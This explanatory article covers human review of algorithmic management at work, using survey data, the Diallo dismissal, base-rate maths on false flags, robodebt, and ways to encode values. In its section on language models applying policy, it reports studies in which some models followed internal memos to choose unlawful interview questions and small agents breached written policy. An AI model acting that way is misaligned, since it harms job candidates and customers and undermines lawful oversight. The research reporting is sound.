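# Human review of algorithmic management and its fit with an organisation's values

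## What algorithmic management is and why its outputs are reviewed

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without artificial intelligence (AI), to do or help with tasks that managers traditionally did, such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work. It includes both a program that builds next week's rota from a few fixed rules and a machine-learning model that scores the tone of a call-centre agent's voice.

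The practice became widely known through platform companies. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, treats Uber as one of the earliest and most studied cases. Uber's software assigns trips, changes prices with demand and scores drivers. Finunions, the Finnish trade unions' office in Brussels, reports in *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026) that ordinary employers have since adopted the practice in sectors including finance, information technology, transport and warehousing.

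Most employers who use such software say that people still make the decisions. That claim means little unless somebody checks the software's output before anyone acts on it. This check is human review, and the person who does it is the reviewer.

### What the software does

Take an invented firm that runs warehouses and employs 4,000 people in them. Its software has a hand in six kinds of managerial work.

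| Function | An output | What happens if nobody steps in |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | A picking list of 42 items for one worker | The list appears on the worker's scanner |
| Scheduling | A rota with four late shifts in a row | The rota goes out to staff |
| Monitoring | A record of 25 minutes without a scan | The record enters the worker's file |
| Evaluation | A score of 61 out of 100 for the month | The score appears on a leaderboard |
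| Pay | A recommendation to withhold a bonus | Payroll leaves the bonus out |
| Discipline | A mark against a worker for a written warning | The worker receives the letter |

The functions use one another's outputs. The 25-minute gap lowers the monthly score, the score decides the bonus, and a run of low scores triggers the warning. If the scanner was broken that afternoon, the mistake affects every later decision, and by the disciplinary stage it looks like a pattern of poor work.

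An output is a score, ranking, recommendation or decision that the system produces about a person or a task. A flag is an output that marks a worker for a warning, discipline or dismissal. California law uses the term automated decision system (ADS) for software whose scores, classifications or recommendations assist or replace human judgement.

Outputs differ from decisions and actions, though in practice the three can merge. A flag on a worker's file is an output, the firm's choice to warn that worker is a decision, and the warning letter is an action, the first of the three to affect the worker. Review belongs between the output and the action. When software automatically sends a letter in response to a flag, the firm has still made a decision, but it did so months earlier, when someone configured the system, without knowing anything about this worker.

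Three terms describe a person's place in that sequence. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect, so the invented firm sends no warning letter until a reviewer has signed it off. With a human on the loop, the software runs by itself while a person monitors it and steps in on exceptions. For example, a shift supervisor watches the picking lists go out and changes one when a forklift blocks an aisle. With a human over the loop, a person sets the system's aims and reviews its results in aggregate, for instance by checking each quarter whether the rota keeps giving night shifts to the same people.

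One firm can sensibly use all three. Nobody could approve each of thousands of picking lists a day, and a bad list wastes a few minutes of a worker's time. Disciplinary flags are far fewer, and a worker can lose their job over a bad one, so the case for a human in the loop is strongest for these flags.

These labels describe a person's place in the process but leave open whether the person does anything. A reviewer can accept an output or override it by changing or rejecting it. Nominal review formally exists but cannot or does not change outcomes. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it enough.

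### How common it is

The best international figures come from a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, run for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports the main results. The survey covered 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, and a firm counted as an adopter if it had at least one of them. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, an article for the news site The Next Web, gives figures for individual tools and reports that the polling company Ipsos did the fieldwork between June and August 2024, in workplaces of 20 or more people.

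The table shows the share of firms whose managers reported having each kind of tool. The Japanese figure for monitoring conversations comes from *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a summary by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD.

| Tool | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 15 | 90% | 79% | 40% |
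| Any tool to evaluate workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Monitoring the content or tone of conversations | 55% | 6% | 8% |
| Sanctioning poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |

The United States and Europe have similar rates in the first row, but the American rate in the last row is nearly seventeen times the European one. American firms also tend to provide more tools. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of American managers said their firms provide ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often provide three to five.

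The reason for the wide gap in sanctioning is unclear. Stan attributes it to the law. The OECD brief lists regulation among several possible reasons why firms avoid the more consequential tools, along with the attitudes of firms and workers and the dialogue between employers and unions. A survey that compares countries at one moment cannot separate these. Stan also reports that 83% of American firms use software to reward good performance, against 13% in Europe, which suggests that law is only part of the explanation. American firms are more likely to use evaluation software of every kind, including the kind that workers have least reason to resist. But the gap for rewards, about six to one, is smaller than the gap for sanctions, so something holds European firms back from automated sanctions in particular.

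All these numbers use the OECD brief's very broad definition, which includes software that collects data about workers without processing it. A note to the brief attributes the high overall rates to that breadth. The numbers also come from managers' reports of which tools their firms have, so the 67% does not measure how many warnings or dismissals began with software, or how many of those a person checked.

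A more recent European poll, a Flash Eurobarometer for the European Commission published in October 2026, covered small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies. It found that 42% use AI or algorithmic management and another 21% plan to, according to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026). The most common use was customer service, which need not involve managing workers. Some 36% named monitoring of performance and productivity, and 30% named logistics, planning and staff scheduling. Accounts of the poll differ on whether these are percentages of all companies or only of those using these tools. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives them as percentages of users, which would mean that about 15% of all the companies use software to monitor performance.

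EUbusiness reports that in the Eurobarometer, 90% of companies say that people take the decisions, and only 2% of decisions are fully automated. These figures are only partly reassuring, because the companies would probably also count a manager who approves every recommendation as taking the decisions, and the poll does not measure how often managers disagree with the software. Of the companies, 49% said they do not trust AI or automated systems for decisions about staff.

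Workers report lower rates than managers do, partly because the questions differ: a firm counts as an adopter even if its software touches only a few of its employees. Finunions cites a report by Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, in which 19% of EU workers report that software tracks how well they work. Some 18% say they get their tasks from software, and for 10% it sets the working hours. Rates run much higher in some kinds of work. FEPS's *Computer in command* (2024), a survey of more than 6,000 union members in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, found that 76% of workers in sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing experience at least one form of algorithmic management. (FEPS is the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, a think tank.)

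### Why a person checks the outputs

The simplest reason to review these outputs is that the data behind them can be wrong. In March 2017 the software developer Ibrahim Diallo was eight months into a three-year contract when his employer's computers began to treat him as a former employee. According to The Conversation's *This man was fired by a computer*, a previous manager had failed to renew his contract on a new computer system, and other automated systems then acted on the missing renewal.

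iTWire's *Sacked by AI, tech worker found humans could do nothing* gives the sequence. On 10 March the supervisor at the gate could not print Diallo a temporary pass, because the system showed his name in red. Diallo got into the building and went to the director, who asked the support team what had happened and learned that his employment had ended on 1 March. The following day he could log in to nothing but his own Linux machine. At lunch two security guards arrived to escort him out, because an email had told them to. Emails about the case then went back and forth between the director and more senior people for three weeks.

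Because the company could not simply reverse the entry, it had to discard Diallo's file and rehire him as a new employee, and he missed three weeks of work (Android Headlines, *A Machine Fired An Employee, And No One Could Do Anything About It*, 2018). In *The Machine Fired Me*, Diallo recalls that his director, manager and co-workers all watched helplessly.

In the terms above, the system produced an output (a record of termination) and a series of actions followed (the deactivated pass, the closed accounts, the guards), but nobody decided to dismiss him. Everyone close to the case could see that the output was wrong, and his manager and director had all the information a reviewer would need. They had no way to stop the process, so the problem was as much their lack of authority as the bad data.

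The Conversation draws a different lesson, that the trouble came from a lack of AI and not from its use. This may be partly right, since a more capable system might have detected that a man with a lapsed contract was still working and alerted someone. But that would have helped only if there was someone to alert who had the power to halt the lockout. Software without any AI did all the damage here, which is a good reason to define algorithmic management broadly and to review simple systems as well as sophisticated ones.

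Correct data can also mislead when it leaves out the facts that explain it. Konjen points to mentoring, informal leadership and creative work, which are hard to measure and so are left out of automated evaluations, and adds that algorithms often lack the context to interpret the data they do have. Suppose a worker's picking rate at the invented firm falls by a fifth in the month when she trains two new colleagues. Her file records the fall accurately but has no field for the reason. Her supervisor could explain it, but a better model trained on the same data could not, because nobody recorded the training.

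A system can also optimise for the wrong thing, even with good data and sufficient context. Items picked per hour is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the firm cares about. It can leave out the firm's stated values, which are the commitments the firm has published or adopted, such as safety, fairness or respect for privacy. A worker who slows down to lift a heavy box properly scores lower on the proxy, even though they are following the firm's commitment to safety.

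Finally, someone has to answer for the decision. A worker who receives a warning is entitled to ask why, in many places by law, and "the system flagged you" is not an adequate answer. In the OECD survey, 28% of the managers who use these tools said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong, their most common concern, and 27% said they could not follow the logic of the tools' decisions or recommendations. A manager who doesn't understand why a tool flagged a worker will find it hard to defend the flag to that worker.

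A fair objection to all this is that managers also make mistakes, and did so before they had the software. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* says the software could make managerial decisions more consistent and objective, and 60% of the managers surveyed thought it improved the quality of their own decisions. That is only their own impression, and they disagreed about bias. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced it, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

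The case for review depends on the reviewer having something the software lacks, such as a fact missing from the file or the authority to weigh safety against speed, not on software being worse than people. A reviewer who sees only the same numbers as the software, with no access to the worker or the supervisor, has little to add and may well do harm.

### How an accurate system produces mostly wrong flags

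Review is also useful because even a system that is good by the usual standard can be wrong about most of the workers it flags. Each month, 80 of the invented firm's 4,000 workers merit a warning under the firm's own policy when all the facts are known. The system flags 200 workers, of whom 70 merit the warning and 130 do not.

| | Merit a warning | Do not merit one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 130 | 200 |
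| Not flagged | 10 | 3,790 | 3,800 |
| Total | 80 | 3,920 | 4,000 |

The system correctly flags 70 workers and correctly leaves 3,790 alone, so it is right about 3,860 of 4,000 workers, or 96.5%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that accuracy even though 130 of the 200 flags, or 65%, are wrong.

Both figures are correct because they measure different things. Accuracy is calculated over all workers, nearly all of whom did nothing to merit a warning and got no flag. The reviewer sees only the 200 flags, so the relevant figure for review is the share of flags that are right, which statisticians call precision. Here it is 70 out of 200, or 35%.

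The rarity of the event does most of the work. The system catches 87.5% of the workers who merit a warning (70 of 80) and wrongly flags only 3.3% of those who do not (130 of 3,920). But the second group is 49 times the size of the first, so a small error rate among the many produces more flags than a high success rate among the few. Written out as a formula, with the share of workers who merit a warning (the base rate) at 2%:

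precision = (0.875 × 0.02) ÷ (0.875 × 0.02 + 0.033 × 0.98) ≈ 0.35

The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on the base rate. If the system keeps the same two rates but 800 workers merit a warning each month instead of 80, it flags 700 people rightly and about 106 wrongly, so only 13% of its flags are wrong. If the firm instead uses it to select workers for dismissal, and only 8 a month merit that, it flags 7 of them along with about 132 others, so 95% of its flags are wrong. Serious misconduct is usually rarer than minor misconduct, so flags for the heaviest penalties will tend to be the least reliable, unless the system is much better at identifying who merits them.

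Better software helps, but many flags can still be wrong even after a large improvement. If the firm halved the number of workers it wrongly flags, from 130 to 65, and still caught the same 70, then 48% of the flags would be wrong. To bring that share down to one in ten, the firm could wrongly flag no more than 7 of the 3,920, an error rate of about 0.2%. The firm could also cut wrong flags by requiring stronger evidence before the system raises one, but it would then miss more of the workers who do merit a warning.

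Accuracy is also a poor guide because a system that never flagged anyone would be more accurate than the firm's actual system. It would be wrong only about the 80 workers who merit a warning, so it would be 98% accurate.

The flags are still a reasonable guide to which files to read. About 35% of flagged workers merit a warning, against 2% of all workers, and a reviewer who reads the 200 flagged files will find 70 of the 80 cases without opening the other 3,800. But a flag alone is poor grounds for a warning. A reviewer who approved all 200 would send out 130 warnings a month that the firm's own policy does not support, while one with all the facts would reject about two flags in three.

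## Turning an organisation's values into criteria for checking outputs

A reviewer who rejects a flag needs a reason that the firm will accept. Suppose the invented firm has publicly committed to putting safety first. A reviewer can't decide from that commitment alone what to do about a worker who packed too slowly on Tuesday. The firm needs criteria, meaning statements specific enough that two reviewers with the same file would usually agree on whether an output meets them. One such criterion is "Time on a required safety check never counts against a worker."

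A firm that has never written any criteria still applies some, because its software settings determine who gets flagged. Those settings usually result from several small decisions, and a stated value can be lost at any of them. This can happen whoever chose the values, which is a matter for the people affected as well as for management.

### How a value gets lost on the way to a flag

The invented firm wants orders to leave on time without anyone getting hurt. It cannot measure that for each worker every day, so it counts units packed per paid hour. This is a reasonable proxy at first, since workers who pack quickly tend to get orders out, and a manager can learn something from the figure. But it measures only speed and leaves out safety.

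Next the firm turns the proxy into a target by setting a standard of 110 units an hour, so workers now have a reason to raise their packing rate. Then the firm makes 110 a threshold by configuring the system to flag workers who fall below it. The threshold discards information that the rate contained, since a worker at 109 gets the same flag as a worker at 70, and a worker at 111 gets none.

Workers then hurry the safety check or skip it. A supervisor who has to explain every flag stops lending people out to train new colleagues, because training lowers the trainers' rates. When the firm resets the standard a year later from its recorded rates, the skipped checks have inflated them, so the standard goes up. Economists call the general effect Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one when people have a reason to influence it. *Algorithmic management isn't the problem* (2025), a commentary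 from the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes how this happens at work. The algorithm lacks some of what workers know about the job, so it gets "good performance" wrong, which leads to resentment and workarounds.

At no point did anyone at the firm decide that safety matters less than speed.

During a shift, a worker packs 840 units in 8 paid hours. The system flags her because her rate of 105 units an hour is below the standard of 110. But she spent one of those hours on a required safety check and an approved medical break. She packed 120 units an hour in the 7 hours available for packing.

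840 ÷ 8 = 105 (flag)

840 ÷ 7 = 120 (no flag)

Both calculations are correct and differ only in the denominator, but that choice determined whether the firm's safety policy had any effect. Whoever chose "paid hours" probably did so because payroll already had the figure.

The effect is larger than it looks. If a worker packs 120 units an hour while packing, and spends *t* hours of an 8-hour shift on other duties and breaks, the system calculates her rate as

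120 × (8 − *t*) ÷ 8

This falls below 110 once *t* passes 40 minutes. To take the full hour and still avoid a flag, she would have to pack about 126 an hour (880 units in 7 hours), while someone who skips the hour needs only 110. In practice, the firm holds anyone who follows its safety policy and takes the full approved hour to a higher standard than the one it publishes.

Changing the denominator to 7 hours corrects the figure for this shift, but a worker could then log any slow hour as a safety check. The firm therefore needs a reliable record of these checks, such as a signed checklist for the packing line. For the medical break, the record should show only that the time was approved. A reviewer does not need the medical reason to calculate the rate, and a firm that also promises to respect privacy should not put it in the file.

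### Robodebt

The Australian government made a similar mistake with a denominator, which harmed hundreds of thousands of people. In *When Algorithms Rule, Values Can Wither* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Dirk Lindebaum, Christine Moser and two co-authors use the case to argue that algorithmic systems put efficiency first without anyone saying so. On their account, the scheme's designers thought that removing human judgement, with its biases and personal values, would make decisions fairer, more rational and much cheaper. But an official who looks into a case can also notice that something other than cost is at stake.

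In University of Alberta's *Study sheds light on the dark side of AI* (2023), Vern Glaser, a co-author of the study, traces the idea to the French philosopher Jacques Ellul, who argued in 1954 that efficiency was becoming the measure of every human activity and stripping away other values. Glaser adds that Facebook can count a person's friends and likes, but these proxies may measure something other than friendship. Once the number exists, people easily forget how much it leaves out.

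The scheme, known as robodebt, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a blog's reprint of the official inquiry's overview, the welfare department compared what recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. It had done this for years, but before robodebt a mismatch only started an inquiry. Officers picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details.

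Under robodebt, the system asked the recipient to explain the mismatch online. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain it or confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided the total income evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It treated the result as what the person had earned in each fortnight. If that average exceeded what a recipient could earn before benefits shrank, the department raised a debt and could add a 10% penalty.

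A hypothetical recipient earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the other half. The employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which is A$500 a fortnight when spread over all 26. Under simplified rules, benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. The system would therefore calculate an overpayment of A$175 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$2,275 in all, even though the recipient earned nothing in those fortnights and owes nothing.

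The law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income because it aimed to support people when they needed it. An annual average doesn't show when people earned their income, so it can misstate their entitlement if their earnings varied. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Professor Whiteford's analysis of government data found that almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings over the period, and many received payments for only part of a year.

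Asking people to correct the figure was a poor safeguard. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, and some letters went to old addresses. Those who logged in and confirmed their annual income got no warning that the system would average it. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system, 99,404 recipients, had debts based on averaging.

The government stopped raising debts on averages alone in November 2019. It later refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and cancelled unpaid debts. The often-quoted figure of 734,000 is the number of overpayments the program claimed to have found, not the number of people. The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, gives the two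 findings most relevant here, that the results were inaccurate and that the method broke the income rules in the Social Security Act. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a settlement requiring the government to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

How much the algorithm contributed to this is debatable. The University of Alberta article calls robodebt a use of AI, but its central calculation was a division. The department ran a manual version in 2015 that relied on the same income data. The pressure came from a savings target, because the budget package containing the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In-house lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, and the proposal that went to Cabinet left averaging out. CEPS would blame those human decisions,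 since it holds that the technology is neutral and that the problem is what people choose to optimise.

That seems right about the cause, but Lindebaum and Moser's group have a good point about the damage. Automation let the department go from about 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week by removing the officers who used to phone people. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum warn in a related essay, *Does algorithmic reckoning harm our ability for moral judgement?*, that people may believe they still control such calculations while the calculations replace their judgement. Robodebt partly fits that description, but some officials knew about the problem and concealed it, and explaining that doesn't require a theory of algorithms.

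Two recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) apply directly to employers. It told the departments to document the basis for their assumptions and the sources of their data, and to open the business rules of automated systems to independent experts. For the invented firm, a single page would be enough, stating that the rate is calculated by dividing by paid hours, who chose that and why. Someone who had to write down the reason might well have noticed the safety check.

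### Four ways to write a value into the system

Once a firm has a criterion, it has to decide where to put it. It can make the criterion a hard constraint that the software may never break, or a weight among several objectives. It can exclude some information from the data or the calculation. Or it can leave the matter to the reviewer as a question that needs an answer before the output takes effect. The invented firm might use all of them:

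| Stated value | Criterion | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | At least 11 hours between shifts | Hard constraint |
| Fairness | Night shifts spread evenly across the team | Weight |
| Safety | Hours on required checks stay out of the packing rate | Exclusion |
| Privacy | Files show approved absence without the medical reason | Exclusion |
| Helping colleagues | Did the worker do useful work that the rate leaves out? | Reviewer's question |

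A hard constraint suits a value that the firm is not willing to trade for anything else. For a rota *x*, the software solves

maximise output(*x*), subject to rest(*x*) ≥ 11 hours

A constraint such as a minimum of 11 hours between shifts applies however much output a shorter gap would gain. Anyone can check whether the software followed the rule, and a worker can understand it without knowing how the rest of the system works. But constraints can conflict. If three people call in sick, it may be impossible to write a rota that satisfies every rule, so the firm needs to decide beforehand who may relax which one. A minimum also tends to become the norm, because software that gains output from shorter gaps will keep scheduling gaps of exactly 11 hours.

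Weights suit values that the firm really is willing to balance. With pace and safety each scored from 0 to 100, and a weight *w* between 0 and 1,

score = *w* × pace + (1 − *w*) × safety

Suppose *w*, the weight on pace, is 0.7 and the remaining 0.3 goes to safety. A worker with 95 for pace and 40 for safety scores 78.5, while a colleague with 75 for pace and 85 for safety scores 78.0 and ranks lower. If *w* drops to 0.6, the scores become 73 and 79, and the order reverses. The two workers tie at a weight of about 0.69, so even a difference as small as that between 0.7 and 0.68, which is unlikely to be debated in a meeting, decides who ranks first. A hard constraint requiring at least 80 for safety would rule out the faster worker at any weight.

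Weights determine how much of one value makes up for a loss in another. If pace is weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, one extra point of pace makes up for losing 2.3 points of safety. Managers make such trades all the time without stating them, so writing the rate down is progress, provided somebody reads it and asks whether the firm would defend it in public.

CEPS favours this approach, which engineers call multi-objective optimisation. Most systems now include the employer's needs, such as staff coverage, expected demand and cost limits. CEPS sees no technical reason to leave out workers' needs, and notes that systems in healthcare, education and business already include measures such as work-life balance and stable schedules. Workers could rate tasks, name preferred colleagues, set a range of weekly hours or a minimum rest period, and update these choices from time to time. CEPS makes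 a persuasive case that this can be done, but gives no figures on how much workers gain. The approach is also in some tension with Glaser's warning, because a "preference satisfaction" score is another proxy. A firm could raise it by granting many trivial requests and refusing the few that matter.

Excluding a fact from the data works well when it should play no part in the decision. Software cannot penalise someone for a medical condition it has no record of, unless other data reveal the condition, as they often do. A worker who has treatment every second Thursday will show shorter hours on those days, whether or not the firm records the reason. Excluding too much also makes some checks impossible, since a firm with no data on disability cannot find out whether disabled workers get more flags. A sensible compromise is to keep such data from the scoring system and the reviewer but make them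 available, under separate control, for audits.

An exclusion also has to be written into the code. The Royal Commission recommended that when a department intends to exclude a group of people from a compliance process, it should clearly document the criteria and include the mechanism in the technical specification. The invented firm may well promise in its safety manual that checks will not count against anyone, yet still divide by 8 when it calculates the packing rate.

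Questions for the reviewer suit things that are hard to measure, such as who helped whom during a shift. Glaser recommends deliberately placing human interventions in algorithmic decisions for this kind of reason, along with evaluations that take several values into account. The wording matters a lot, because a reviewer can easily just say yes to "Is this flag fair?" but has to find something out to answer "What did the worker do in the hours without scans, and who confirmed it?" A five-minute question adds about 17 hours a month across the invented firm's 200 flags. Answers will also vary more between reviewers than the results of a constraint would. So it makes little sense to ask a person whether there were 11 hours between two shifts, which software can check perfectly, or to have software judge whether somebody was a good colleague.

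### Language models that apply a written policy

An employer can also give a language model the written policy and ask whether a case complies. The model works from the policy's own words, which seems to remove the need for a proxy. Research from 2026 suggests that current models can be useful for this, but that their answers depend on factors that should not affect them.

*PolicyGuard* (2026), which checks contracts against company policy, notes that a model can give different answers to identical inputs even with the setting for randomness at zero. Its method splits the judgement into smaller structured steps, and 97% of its decisions stayed the same across ten runs. The rest mostly concerned a few ambiguous clauses. Running a tool several times could therefore be an inexpensive way to find cases for human review, since a person could check those where its answers differ. Consistent answers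 are less informative, because a tool can repeat the same mistake in every run.

The material shown to the model alongside a case has a larger effect. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied refund, warranty and claim requests under paraphrased versions of nine public policies. They picked 65 close calls and showed each one to the model with three very similar past cases, as a decision-support system might. Changing only the recorded decisions on those past cases from denied to approved raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39 percentage points. The effect fell to about 22 points when they told the model that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria.

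Larger models did better on this test. Yao and colleagues detected no pull towards past decisions in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. But when past cases were shown without any decision, their facts moved all six Claude and GPT models in the opposite direction. Past cases that deserved approval lowered the approval rate for the new case by 13 to 41 points. In one example, a guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The complaint looks minor next to those of guests who had no water at all, and DeepSeek turns it down. When the past complaints are weak, it looks serious and DeepSeek approves it.

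Disciplinary cases could well show the same effects, though Yao and colleagues did not test any. If the invented firm approved every flag last year, about two in three of its stored warnings were wrong by its own policy, and a smaller model that consulted them would learn to issue more warnings. Removing the old decisions would not make the tool neutral, because a borderline case would still look better or worse depending on the cases around it. However, Yao and colleagues deliberately used hard requests, and human annotators found that the policy did not directly decide 35 of the 40 they examined, so some of the model's apparent inconsistency comes from vagueness in the policy.

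A model may also follow a policy that it should refuse. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) had 18 models choose 25 job-interview questions from a list of 200, 50 of them unlawful under US federal law. Given only a job description, the models chose unlawful questions at most 6.6% of the time. When they were also given an internal policy memo with mandatory topics, or a memo about an insurer's demand that candidates have no pre-existing conditions, the worst models did so more than 40% of the time, compared with 25% for picking at random. Instructions to obey the law reduced the violations but did not end them. Human resources professionals also did worse under pressure, though not as badly as several of the models.

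Newer models resisted much better. With the insurer's memo, the rate was 41.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.6% for GPT-5.4, and stronger models have come out since. An employer with an old or cheap model built into its HR software benefits less from that progress. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) found at least one breach of written policy in 123 of 164 customer-service runs by one small open model, and in 151 of 163 by another.

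Using a second model to check the first is difficult. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared automated judges of whether AI agents had followed policy. The judges scored 0.595 to 0.672 on the study's measure of agreement, while answering "compliant" every time scored 0.688. The strongest judge did worse when given the policy document. People agreed with one another only 65% to 74% of the time until the researchers narrowed the question to outcomes. The paper recommends turning each policy clause into a condition that software can test against single events, and separating out the parts that need interpretation. This is the same division as between constraints and reviewer's questions.

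Sometimes an organisation's policy contradicts itself. *CLASH* (2026) used language models to search real policy documents for contradictions, and people confirmed five across two organisations. In one, a regulation allows the dismissal of staff without permanent status at any time with no right to file a grievance, while another lets them file one if the organisation misapplied a regulation. A reviewer who had to decide whether such a dismissal followed policy could defend either answer. It is better to find such contradictions before reviewing the first case than during an appeal.

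### Why reviewing cases does not repair the target

Suppose the invented firm has good criteria and an excellent reviewer, who rejects every flag caused by a safety check, so no worker gets a warning for following the safety policy. But the system still calculates the packing rate by dividing by paid hours, and everyone on the floor knows it. Some of the 3,800 workers without a flag avoided one by skipping the check. The reviewer never sees their files, because they did well by the system's measure. The reviewer can therefore judge every flag correctly while some workers still skip the checks.

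Case-by-case review catches wrong outputs, but a system with the wrong target also does harm through outputs that look right and through what people do to avoid being flagged. A study for the European Parliament's research service, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), is consistent with this but does not prove it. It concludes that most current systems assist managers rather than replace them, yet often intensify work even with human oversight. For example, a Swedish transport system optimises pick-ups and drop-offs but leaves drivers too little time to eat or use the toilet. A dispatcher could approve each trip without finding an error, because the fault is in what the schedule optimises.

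The study also used a 2024 survey of European workers to compare people under algorithmic management with similar people in the same country, sector and occupation. It then checked whether a formal procedure to contest or review the system's decisions made a difference.

| Outcome | Share of workers reporting it | Difference under algorithmic management | Clear improvement with a procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
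| Stress | 23.9% | +6.2 points | No |
| Work is bad for their health | 26.9% | +4.8 points | No |
| Able to get an hour off | 67.7% | −6.3 points | Yes |
| Good work-life balance | 84.1% | −2.4 points | No |
| Enough rest between workdays | 82.6% | −2.3 points | No |

The one improvement makes sense because refusing someone an hour off is a single decision that a person can reverse. When stress comes from a target that applies all day, there is no single decision to reverse. This is only one interpretation of the numbers. They come from a single point in time, so they cannot establish that the software caused the stress. The survey also recorded only whether a review procedure existed, not whether it worked, and many of these procedures may be nominal. Still, if having a procedure were enough to relieve the pressure, the stress figures should have shown some sign of it.

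Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) uses the same survey, so it is not independent confirmation, but it reports separately on monitoring, task allocation and scheduling. Employees under algorithmic management report higher demands, particularly in the amount and pace of work, and more job strain, which Eurofound defines as demands that exceed a worker's resources for meeting them. Performance monitoring has the most consistent link with poor health and well-being. In jobs that are already strained, it is associated with a small further increase in exhaustion and work-family conflict. Automated task allocation neither worsens nor eases strain, and automated scheduling may ease it slightly.

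So the packing rate deserves attention before the picking lists. The human over the loop, who sets the system's aims, can change it, but at many firms never sees a rejected flag. Robodebt had the same gap. Tribunal members repeatedly cancelled debts on appeal because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department obtained other evidence for those cases and otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because they were unpublished. Averaging continued until a Federal Court challenge forced the government to give it up.

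The invented firm can close that gap with little extra work. Reviewers record which criterion each rejected flag failed and send the list each month to whoever owns the standard. If reviewers cite the same safety check in 40 rejections in one month, that person changes the denominator. Auditors who later apply the criteria have to look for skipped safety checks themselves, because the system never flags them.

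## Consulting the people affected and hearing their appeals

The invented firm could have learned that the safety check takes time away from packing by asking any packer before its system flagged anyone, but it never asked. Workers can influence a system through consultation before the firm starts using it, or through an appeal after a decision. Consultation can change the standard for everyone, whereas an appeal usually changes the outcome for one person.

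### Who the stakeholders are and where they disagree

Workers, line managers, customers and owners have a stake in the firm's packing standard. Workers want a target they can reach without skipping a break or a check. Line managers want orders out on time, but also enough freedom to lend someone out for training. Customers want the right goods quickly, and owners want low costs and no lawsuits. These interests overlap a good deal, since a mistaken warning helps none of these groups, but they sometimes conflict.

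When a ride-hailing passenger complains that a driver threatened her, the platform may consider deactivation, which means blocking his account so that he can no longer work. The driver can't answer the complaint unless he knows which trip it is about, but the passenger has good reason to keep that from him, since he may have dropped her off at home. In Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*, an Uber spokesperson describes trying to give "enough information to allow the driver to respond" without identifying the rider.

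Drivers have reasons to want more detail about the complaints against them. Schwartz, Weber and Brown (2023), in *Deactivation with and without Representation*, studied drivers in Seattle and held focus groups with 16 of them. Many had lost their accounts over complaints that were fabricated, retaliatory or racially biased, according to the study's text as quoted by The Columbian. This finding relies on what the drivers themselves reported, but a driver whose report is true could hardly prove it without knowing which trip the complaint was about.

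When a passenger complains about a driver, every detail that helps the driver find his recording of the trip also helps him work out who complained. Suppose he made 60 trips that week. If the platform names only the week, he has to search all 60. Naming the day might narrow the search to 12 trips, and naming the hour might narrow it to two.

The reviewer can resolve part of this conflict by matching the complaint to the trip. The platform could tell the driver the day and the nature of the allegation, he could hand over all his recordings from that day, and the reviewer could watch the right one. Uber already lets drivers see reports in its app, reply to them and upload recordings. Without a recording, the reviewer may have only two conflicting accounts, and someone has to weigh the risk of leaving a dangerous driver on the road against the risk of taking away an innocent driver's income.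 A platform should decide how to weigh these risks before it receives any complaints, and it can weigh them differently for a threat than for a rude remark. It could also suspend drivers on pay while it investigates, which would protect passengers and make the owners, rather than the driver, bear the cost of the uncertainty.

### What each form of participation lets workers change

Firms use the word "consultation" for very different things. The table shows what four forms of participation would mean for the packing standard.

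| Form | What the invented firm does | What workers can change |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Announces the standard of 110 and the start date | Nothing in the system |
| Consulting | Asks for comments on a draft, then decides | Whatever management agrees to change |
| Co-designing | Has packers help define and test the measure | Details, within aims that management has set |
| Collective bargaining | Negotiates a binding agreement with a union | Anything the agreement covers, including whether the firm may use the rate for discipline |

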